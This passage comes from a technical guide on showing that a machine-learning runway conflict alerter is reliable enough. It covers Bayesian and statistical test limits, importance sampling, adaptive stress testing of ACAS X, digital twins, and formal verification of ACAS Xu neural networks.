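A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. The same formula works approximately for demands, so after 2,995 conflicts without a miss, the alerter has about an 81% chance of catching all of the next year's 700.

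Neither paper rules out the alerter's target, which is a rate per demand. Littlewood and Strigini mention that British nuclear guidelines let operators assume a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, but no lower. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing even to their billion-to-one requirement takes only 16 days. The alerter seems to fit this exception, but the airport doesn't have 2,995 independent recorded conflicts to test it on, even though a computer could run that many in five minutes at that speed.

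Others are more hopeful about measuring software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, while noting that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

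### What earlier evidence can add

A Bayesian calculation includes what the assessor knew before the test, which the rule of three ignores. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible miss rates based on earlier evidence, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the system is good enough, which is more useful than the 95% in the rule of three. That 95% means that a system with too high a miss rate would have at least a 95% chance of failing the test.

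Few assessors could justify an exact probability for every possible miss rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach now called *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini, Zhao and others have since extended. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds, among all priors consistent with those beliefs, the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

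Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the simplest version. Before the test, the assessor believes with probability θ that the miss rate is no higher than ε, a goal stricter than the required limit b. In the worst case consistent with this belief, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, which makes a clean run as unlikely as possible. A system that doesn't meet the goal is only just worse than b, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. After n demands without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within b is at least

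θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For the alerter, b is 1 in 1,000. Suppose its developers aimed for an ε of 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 75% confident that they succeeded. After 2,050 demands without a failure, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.815 and (1 − b)ⁿ is 0.129, so the confidence is 0.611 / (0.611 + 0.032), or 95%. This takes about a third fewer demands than the rule of three requires, but the saving depends almost entirely on the assessor's initial 75% confidence.

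| Confidence before the test that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | Years at 35 airports | Years if only conflicts that people fail to resolve count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4,490 | 6.4 | 128 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 4.7 | 93 |
| 75% | 2,050 | 2.9 | 59 |
| 90% | 830 | 1.2 | 24 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who is 95% confident before testing needs no tests, because the prior already gives the conclusion. The number of tests needed also depends on the goal. If the 75% confidence applied to a goal of 1 in 2,000, the assessor would need about 3,690 demands without a failure, more than the rule of three requires.

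An approver should therefore ask what evidence supports θ. This could include tests by another organisation, robustness results and experience with similar systems, but not the 2,050 demands, because that would count them twice. A good development process is only limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed in the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 92% after ten successes out of ten, and the calculation assumes that someone has verified that each earlier system met its target.

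The details of a prior can affect how much testing is needed, even when the prior looks neutral. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example that requires 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. An assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands handled without failure. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rate, the worst case consistent with those probabilities requires between 39,294 and 46,861 demands, depending on where the ranges divide, which is about ten times as many.

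A miss is also more damaging under this method. If the assessor's only prior belief is about the goal, one miss reduces their confidence to zero, however many demands the alerter has handled. This is because a system that meets the goal might never miss, so in the worst case the miss means that this system doesn't meet it. To regain confidence, the assessor needs grounds for a lower limit on the miss rate, for example that no such system misses fewer than 1 in a million demands. With that limit and the 75% prior, one miss raises the total number of demands needed from 2,050 to about 8,760.

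Salako and Muhammad (2026) extend this to classifiers that can fail in two ways, by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred may conclude that a modest number of further successes would restore confidence. Knowing the type of error can make that number much larger. In one of their examples, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. If the assessor knows the type of error and has a lower limit for each type, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor would calculate without knowing the type. If the assessor has a lower limit only for the two types together, no number of further successes is enough.

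An airport should log misses and false alerts separately. A combined error rate would make a switched-off alerter look good, because the alerter would be scored as correct on every movement without a conflict.

### Replayed recordings are not independent

All these calculations assume that the demands are independent. Suppose testers take 150 real conflicts and replay each one 20 times with small changes to the weather or the timing, which gives 3,000 tests. If the alerter handles one version of a conflict, it will probably handle the other 19. At the extreme, if all 20 versions of a conflict always have the same result, the testers have only 150 independent demands, and the bound is 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000.

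Salako and Zhao represent partial dependence by the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If this is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. A system that fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 then has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. The testers would need about 30,000 tests to bring the chance back to 5%.

In their Bayesian version, if an assessor even slightly suspects that the tests are positively correlated, confidence in the software rises at first and then falls as the tests keep passing. A very long run without failures could mean that the software is excellent, but it could also mean that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. Confidence levels off instead of falling if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults, but that would be hard to justify for a trained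 model.

The safest approach is to count each real event once, however many versions of it the testers replay. To count the versions as additional evidence, they need to show that the results vary. If the system passes every test, there are no misses to compare, but the testers can compare warning times. If 20 versions of one conflict all produce an alert 22 seconds before the collision, while warning times for other conflicts range from 16 to 40 seconds, the extra versions add little evidence.

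### Staged tests don't match real use

The rule of three also assumes that tests follow the operational profile. A staged test rarely does, because airports stage conflicts in daylight, in good weather and with drivers who know what is coming. The chance of a clean run depends on the number of tests nᵢ in each condition and the miss rate mᵢ there, and is approximately e^(−Σnᵢmᵢ). At 95% confidence, the tests therefore show only that Σnᵢmᵢ is at most 3. If condition i makes up a share pᵢ of real demands, the highest overall miss rate consistent with this is

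3 × the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ.

When each condition's share of the tests matches its share of demands, this bound reduces to 3/n. At the airport where 1 demand in 100 occurs in fog, 30 of the 2,995 tests are in fog, and the run meets the target. If a second airport, where 1 demand in 10 occurs in fog, relies on the same tests, pᵢ/nᵢ for fog is 0.1/30 and the bound is about 1 in 100, which is about ten times the target.

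Testers should calculate pᵢ/nᵢ for every condition that could affect the alerter and add tests where the ratio is largest. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, each condition needs at least its share of 2,995 tests. At the first airport, 3,000 staged tests with half in fog would not be enough, because too few would be in clear weather. The assessor could accept fewer tests in clear weather given separate evidence that the system misses less often there. An airport unsure of its share of fog should use the highest plausible figure.

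### The record of real conflicts has gaps

An assessor can count misses only among recorded conflicts. Suppose the record includes 95% of all conflicts, and the alerter catches all of these but misses half of the rest. The assessor would count no misses, although the true miss rate is 1 in 40. If nobody knows how the alerter handles unrecorded conflicts, the record must include at least 99.9% of all conflicts to show on its own that the alerter meets the target.

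Salako and Muhammad use a rule set in advance to decide whether the monitor should have intervened. The rule does not use the monitor's output, so the monitor is not judged against its own results. However, their calculations do not allow for errors in the labels this rule produces.

One check is to compile a second list from a different source. Suppose incident reports give 380 conflicts and a review of camera recordings gives 360, with 342 on both lists. The capture-recapture formula then estimates a total of about 400, and the two lists together contain 398. If the alerter caught every listed conflict but missed the other two, its miss rate would be 1 in 200. The true total could be higher, because fog could keep a conflict off both lists.

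Reviewers should check every case where two tracks came unusually close, because a random sample of traffic would probably contain no conflicts. If there is one conflict per 20,000 movements, a sample of 1,000 movements would contain 0.05 conflicts on average. Reviewers should also find these cases with a sensor that the alerter does not rely on, because a search of the alerter's own data would miss any truck that never appeared in it.

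### Retraining breaks the link to old evidence

A test result applies to the version tested. Salako and Muhammad say their results hold only between significant updates, and count both further training and a changed alert threshold as significant. Retraining on new convoy recordings could make the alerter better at handling convoys but unintentionally worse at detecting a single car.

If the 35 airports retrain the alerter every year, each version is in service for about 700 conflicts. If it misses none of them, that record supports an upper limit of 1 in 234 on its miss rate. With monthly retraining, each version is in service for about 58 conflicts, and a record with no misses supports a limit of 1 in 20. On either schedule, no version's service record alone could support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

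Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix for the cause of a miss can do unlimited harm. They say the way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper describes a more cautious rule by Littlewood and Wright, who assume that the fix made no difference and keep counting the failure that developers naturally want to discard. In the example that required 4,602 clean demands, one failure raises the total to 9,229 under this rule.

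Old evidence can still help if the owner can show that the new version is no worse. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the target, and 90% confident that the new one misses no more conflicts than the old one. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the target too. To justify the 90% figure, testers can run both versions on the same conflicts and look for any where the old one gave a timely alert and the new one didn't. If there are none in n conflicts, the new version's miss rate is at most about 3/n above the old one's. This comparison needs as many conflicts as the original test, but testers can use old recordings instead of waiting for new ones.

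However, the developers must never have seen these recordings. An airport group that expects to retrain should keep several sealed sets of conflicts and test each major version on an unused one. At 700 conflicts a year, collecting a set of 2,995 takes more than four years, which limits how often the group can retrain and still have this evidence for each new version.

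## Searching simulations for failures

Collecting 2,995 real conflicts would take 35 airports more than four years. A computer can simulate that many in minutes, including some too dangerous to stage, such as a truck pulling out in front of a landing jet. Developers of airborne collision avoidance systems have long relied on simulation because real collisions are too rare to test against. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) puts the current rate for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, or one every nine years worldwide. The same methods could test a runway alerter, if the simulated conflicts resemble real ones.

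### Encounter models

An *encounter model* describes statistically how aircraft or vehicles come close to each other. Analysts fit it to recorded traffic and then draw as many artificial encounters from it as they need. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar recordings of the whole of US airspace. It first supplies the aircraft's starting positions, speeds and headings. Then, for each second of the encounter, it supplies the pilots' next actions, such as a turn or a change in climb rate. If s₀ is the starting situation and xₜ stands for the actions at second t, the probability of the whole encounter is

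p(s₀) × p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …,

where each factor depends on the situation sₜ at that moment. Common kinds of encounter therefore turn up often in the sample and rare kinds seldom, as in real traffic.

A model for the example airport would have to include vehicles, their spacing, their transponders and when each one starts to move. A convenient assumption can remove a hazard from such a model. Suppose the analysts place every vehicle independently, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of being near a given crossing. If a fire truck is there, the chance that six others are there too is 1 in 64 million. But fire trucks answering the same call arrive together, and 1 in 100 conflicts at this airport involves a convoy.

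The airport also cannot simply borrow a model made for another purpose. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) points out that encounters designed to trigger a last-minute avoidance manoeuvre may not suit a test of a system meant to keep aircraft well apart.

The choice of encounters can change a failure rate enormously. Airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. Engineers wrote TCAS as a long list of if-then rules. Its replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses instructions that a computer worked out in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters. The usual measure of failure for both systems is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

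Lee and colleagues reproduce figures from Lincoln Laboratory for one version of ACAS X. The probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 5,700 in a set of about 6 million simulated encounters, and 1 in 53 in another set of 100,000. ACAS X did 20% better than TCAS in the first set and 54% better in the second. An approver given a simulated miss rate should therefore ask which encounters it came from and how they compare with the airport's own traffic.

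### Making a rare failure common

Suppose the runway alerter misses a conflict only when the vehicles form a convoy and the first truck starts to move when the aircraft is just seconds away. If each condition occurs independently in 1 conflict in 100, the alerter misses 1 conflict in 10,000. Testers who draw conflicts straight from the encounter model need a million runs to see about 100 misses, which gives an estimate of the miss rate with a typical error of 10%.

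*Importance sampling* gives about the same precision with 1,000 runs. The testers alter the model so that half of the conflicts involve a convoy and a fifth involve a late start. One run in ten now fails, so they again see about 100 failures. To correct for the alteration, they give each run a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For a failed run, this is

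(0.01 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.2) = 0.001.

The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs, or 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, which is 1 in 10,000.

This worked because the testers knew which conditions to make more common. Suppose the alerter also misses some cars travelling on their own, which adds 1 miss in every 500 conflicts. Suppose too that the testers are worried about convoys and put one in every run. No run would then contain a car on its own, so this failure could not appear and the weights could not correct for its absence. The testers would report a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 21 in 10,000, more than twice the limit. The wrong figure would also look precise, because it would be based on about 200 simulated failures.

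A sensible precaution is to draw some runs from the unaltered model as well. With 2,000 such runs, the testers would have a 98% chance of seeing the failure with single cars at least once. They would have only an 18% chance of seeing an overlooked failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs, so the precaution mainly protects against overlooking more probable failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling makes chosen conditions more frequent, but some failures need a particular sequence of events, each of them fairly ordinary. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for these sequences with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It works as follows:

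1. Testers start the simulator from one encounter.
2. At each simulated second, the learning program selects the disturbances, meaning anything in the simulation that is normally left to chance, such as a pilot's turn or a gust of wind.
3. The simulator moves forward one second. It returns the likelihood of those disturbances, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the aircraft came.
4. The program receives the logarithm of the likelihood as its reward for that second. When the encounter ends, it receives a bonus if there was a failure, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if there was not.
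5. The program repeats the encounter thousands of times and returns the sequences with the highest total reward.

The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a sequence that brings two aircraft within 1,000 feet scores better than one that leaves them a mile apart. The logarithms make the search favour likely failures. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods themselves, so three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each (a total of −6.9) score better than one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 (−11.5). Without this term, the program could always cause a collision by making one pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last moment.

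Lee and colleagues used a method called Monte Carlo tree search to decide which disturbances to try. The program stores the sequences it has tried as a branching tree. At each branch, it usually takes the option with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward from that option so far, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the program has taken the option, and c is a constant. The second term is large for options it has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on the first promising sequence.

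The FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers couldn't read, so they let the learning program choose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the program could return to any earlier point by replaying them. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes this method as a way to avoid controlling every part of a complicated simulator. An airport could use the method to test a supplier's alerter without seeing the code or the trained model.

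### Failures found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues ran these searches on prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with up to 2,000 repetitions each, and 18 searches ended in a near mid-air collision. They also ran 100 searches with three aircraft that started on a circle, all heading for its centre, and 25 ended in a near mid-air collision. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found no near mid-air collisions.

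The 18% can't be read as a failure rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the program then picked the most harmful disturbances it could find. The likelihoods are probability densities, so they can rank sequences but can't show how often a failure occurs. Even the ranking can mislead. A failure that can happen through 1,000 different sequences, each with a probability of 1 in a million, is ten times as frequent as one that can happen through only one sequence with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the search would rank the second higher.

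The scenarios themselves were more useful. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft and flew towards it. In some encounters with three aircraft, the fault was in how the ACAS X units coordinate, which they do by exchanging messages in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from the other two normally stays level while they pass above and below. The search found cases in which all three received contradictory messages, so none of them moved out of the way.

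The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who already knew about the coordination fault and, like the TCAS team, were working on it. Other findings involved a compromise between preventing collisions and avoiding unnecessary alerts. If one aircraft suddenly dives towards another, an earlier alert might prevent the collision, but a system that allowed for such dives would also alert more often when nothing was wrong. Lee and colleagues considered these dives extremely rare.

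They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the program for encounters in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten best sequences from each of 2,700 starting situations, 27,000 in total. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of them, and when they reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39. The 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, and these counts are more informative because sequences from the same start are often similar. In some cases that only TCAS resolved, ACAS X had alerted later, which is also how it avoids many unnecessary alerts. The results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the US standards body RTCA accepted as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

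The side-by-side version would be valuable to an airport group that retrains its alerter. A program could search for conflicts in which the old version warned in time and the new one didn't, rather than relying on a sealed set of recordings to include one.

### Scenarios from a language model

A search changes what happens within an encounter, but someone still has to supply the starting situation. Researchers have begun to use language models for this. Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers ask a language model to create traffic scenarios with a given number of aircraft, routes and interactions (situations in which a controller has to act).

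*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 on this task. The researchers varied one feature at a time, such as the number of aircraft (from 2 to 30), and averaged the results over ten artificial sectors of airspace. GPT-5 met nearly every request at the first attempt, and met all of them when a program pointed out its errors and let it try again.

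These tests measured whether the scenarios matched the request, not whether they exposed failures that other methods would miss. A scenario written this way also has no probability attached, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The map's points were 20 nautical miles apart, which is far too coarse for a runway. For now, a language model is best used to suggest situations that analysts left out of their encounter model. An analyst could give it accident reports from other airports, ask for similar situations at this one, and start a stress test from each.

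### How closely a simulation matches real traffic

An inaccurate simulator can produce failures that would not happen in reality, which wastes testers' time but does little harm if they check each one. It can also leave out failures that would happen, and checking the simulated failures will not reveal these.

The ACAS X study had both problems. ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before it tells them to manoeuvre, which makes them less likely to dive suddenly towards another aircraft, but the simulator left out this effect. It also gave ACAS X perfect sensor readings and assumed that pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. A runway simulator with perfect sensors could never reproduce the LaGuardia failure, because the seven trucks involved would always appear as seven tracks.

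Project Bluebird has published unusually detailed checks of its simulator, a *digital twin* (a virtual copy that uses data from the real system) of the high-altitude airspace controlled from London. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) says that the simulator draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Users can replace the recorded traffic in one sector with simulated aircraft, hand control of them to an AI system, and run that sector at about 50 times normal speed.

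The twin predicts each flight using a standard model of aircraft performance, with corrections learned from local data. When the researchers compared its predictions with a week of real traffic, the corrections reduced the average error for Boeing 737-800s in descent from 23 to 17 knots in airspeed and from 1,009 to 566 feet per minute in descent rate. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the model may have trained on some of the test flights. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues say that the training data came from July to September 2019.

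The twin can also generate a range of plausible flights, which the researchers compared with real descents that they had kept out of training. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of descent time was 0.158, which means that at some point the share of real descents already finished differs from the simulated share by about 16 percentage points. This measure is almost unaffected by rare behaviour. If the twin left out the strangest 1 in 1,000 descents, the gap would change by no more than 0.001, although those descents might cause most of the conflicts.

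Whether the match is good enough depends on what the simulation is for. The researchers also reproduced 31 exercises from the NATS training course for controllers. Average errors were well below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, the limits within which instructors thought a mismatch would not matter. That accuracy is reasonable for judging whether an AI system keeps aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, but it would be useless for counting near mid-air collisions, because the 2.5-nautical-mile limit is 30 times the 500 feet that defines one.

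The twin is weakest on unusual events. Its developers leave emergency, military and police flights out of the data, and users have to set up airspace incursions, radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough even for training and testing AI systems. They say operational use would require stricter limits and further evidence, including a search for failure modes and measures of extreme errors instead of averages.

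*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a Bluebird case study of an imagined live trial, notes that an AI system trained on clean, complete simulated data would depend in live use on radar and flight-plan feeds that can be noisy, late or missing. The system and the controller might both fail to notice when a feed had degraded.

An airport can measure the part of the gap between simulation and reality that most affects its alerter. Suppose its simulator merges the echoes of trucks less than 20 metres apart, but the real radar merges them at up to 50 metres. An alerter that handles every simulated convoy with 30-metre spacing could fail with a real one. The airport would find this error in an afternoon by varying the spacing in its staged convoy tests and comparing the real echoes with the simulated ones.

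### What "96% confidence" could mean

In May 2026, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said that three companies competing to supply the agency's SMART planning system had each built a digital twin of US airspace. He said the twins represented how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator*, which does not say what the companies measured.

The 96% figure might be the share of flights that arrived within some tolerance of the predicted time, or how often the predicted range contained the real value. It might also be a statistical confidence level, but then it would have to apply to a specific claim, such as that the error is below a stated size. Any of these could be useful for planning traffic flows.

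A digital twin can match nearly all of an airport's traffic and still misrepresent rare events. At the example airport, which has 400,000 movements and 20 conflicts a year, a simulation with no conflicts could still match 399,980 movements, or 99.995%. A simulation that matched 96% would be wrong about 16,000 movements a year, and all 20 conflicts could be among them. Anyone testing an alerter on a digital twin should ask how well it reproduces past conflicts and near misses, especially ones its developers did not use to build it.

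### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found no near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether none was possible or the program failed to find one. Finding nothing is stronger evidence of safety if the search was likely to detect any fault that existed.

Suppose an assessor believes there is a 30% chance that the alerter has a serious fault of some kind. If the search would find 90% of such faults and it finds nothing, the chance that the alerter has one falls to

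(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

If the search would find only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 26%.

Testers can estimate the search's success rate by planting faults. One team plants them in copies of the alerter, and a second team searches the copies without knowing what the faults are. In conventional software, the first team can change a rule, for instance by making the alerter ignore vehicles that have stood still for a minute. In a trained model, the team can remove every convoy from the training data and retrain, then confirm with direct tests that the copy misses convoys. Some copies should have no planted fault, so that the second team can't assume every copy has one.

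If the search finds all 20 planted faults, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 14% on the share of similar faults it would miss. Lowering that limit to 5% requires planting 59 faults and finding them all. The faults should also vary in rarity. If a search finds every fault triggered by 1 conflict in 100 but none triggered by 1 in 100,000, it stops being reliable somewhere between those two rates.

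The ACAS X study included a test of this kind by accident. Its search found a real coordination fault, and the researchers learned that the fault was already known only when they discussed their results with the developers. One success is too little evidence to estimate the success rate, but real faults make better tests than invented ones, because people tend to invent the kind of fault they would look for anyway. An airport could test its search by recreating past failures. For example, it could give a copy of its alerter the departure thresholds that kept ASDE-X from alerting at Kennedy in April 2024, or make the simulated radar merge nearby trucks, and then check whether the search finds the consequences without guidance.

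Planted faults test only whether the search can find failures that the simulator can represent. If the simulated radar never merges echoes, a search could find all 59 planted faults and still never produce a convoy that the alerter misses. The simulator should be compared with the airport's real sensors before the airport spends months searching.

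## Proving properties of a neural network

A search can always overlook a fault. For some neural networks, engineers can use *formal verification* to prove that no fault of a certain kind exists. They might prove that an alerter gives an alert for every truck position within 30 metres of the centreline and every aircraft speed from 100 to 160 knots. The proof would cover every combination of position and speed in those ranges, including those that a million tests would miss. However, it would apply only to those ranges and only to the property that the engineers wrote down.

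### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose part of an alerter combines two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, x₁, is the confidence from radar that a vehicle is on the runway, and x₂ is the confidence from a camera. The network has one neuron of the kind introduced earlier, which replaces a negative number with zero and is called a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU):

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = x₂ + h.

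The system alerts if the score y is at least 0.5. The engineers want to prove that it always alerts when x₁ is between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.9.

The quickest method is to carry these ranges through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so h lies between 0 and 0.8, and y lies between 0.2 and 1.7. Because 0.2 is below 0.5, this doesn't prove the property. It doesn't disprove it either, because the calculation added the lowest h to the lowest x₂, and the two can't occur together. The engineers can get a better answer by splitting the problem into two cases:

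- If x₁ is at least x₂, then h = x₁ − x₂ and y = x₁, which is at least 0.6.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h = 0 and y = x₂, which is more than x₁ and therefore more than 0.6.

The score is at least 0.6 in both cases, so the system always alerts. If the threshold were 0.7, the property would be false, and x₁ = 0.6 with x₂ = 0.2 would be a *counterexample*, an input that violates it.

Within each case the network is a simple linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But every ReLU can be on or off, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten units can produce up to 1,024 cases, and 300 up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Verification programs avoid most of the splitting by using the ranges to work out in advance which units are always on or always off. If x₂ were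 never above 0.6 in the example, x₁ − x₂ could not be negative, and there would be only one case to check.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Much of the early work on network verification used ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the precomputed advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

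Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network scores five options (a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed), and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

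The networks only approximate the table, so they may sometimes give different advice. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a wrong answer could still lie between the tested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore looked for proofs. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear constraints. It searches for an input that violates the property as follows:

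1. It assigns a trial value to every quantity in the network, and lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily disagree.
2. It corrects the values that break a constraint, one at a time.
3. If it has to correct the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case.
4. It stops when all the values are consistent, which gives a counterexample, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves the property.

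Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others. The table gives results for seven of the ten properties and times only for completed checks.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
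| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Both hold for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
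| If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

The other three properties each concerned one network, and all three held. Altogether, Reluplex proved the property in 130 of 171 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and gave no answer in five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the fault was in the property rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The failure in the last row was a real error, because the network's output did not match the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

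### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Even if every piece of advice is sensible on its own, the aircraft may still collide. A left turn might be reasonable now and a right turn reasonable five seconds later, but together they could put the aircraft back on its original course. *Closed-loop verification* therefore includes how the aircraft move in response. One method has four steps:

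1. Divide all the possible positions, headings and speeds into small cells.
2. For each cell, find every piece of advice that the network could give there.
3. Calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next if they followed that advice.
4. Mark the cells in which the aircraft collide, then mark every cell from which they could reach a marked one, and repeat until there are no more to mark.

Every unmarked cell is safe, and some marked cells may be too, because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft could go. Smaller cells reduce the overestimate, but halving them along five dimensions produces 32 times as many.

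*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports that a method of this kind proved the safety of two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) aims to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent near mid-air collisions, and notes that no such proof yet existed. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then found that the networks don't always do so. Their analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate and ideal manoeuvres, and another aircraft that only flew straight. These assumptions favour the system, so a failure under them is strong evidence that the design is unsafe, though a proof of safety under them would have been weak evidence.

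For a runway alerter, a closed-loop proof would have to include the controller, the driver and the pilots. Engineers could assume a range of reaction times for each, but the proof would not apply if someone reacted more slowly or not at all.

### What verification programs can do now

These early results no longer show what verification can do. Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and the 2026 results cover 13 programs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

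The 2026 competition included 186 checks of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Three programs settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 checks, which appear to test the first property in the table above. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per completed check on that property, on older hardware.

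| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Share settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Photo classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Photo classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Photo classification (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62%, apart from one doubtful result |

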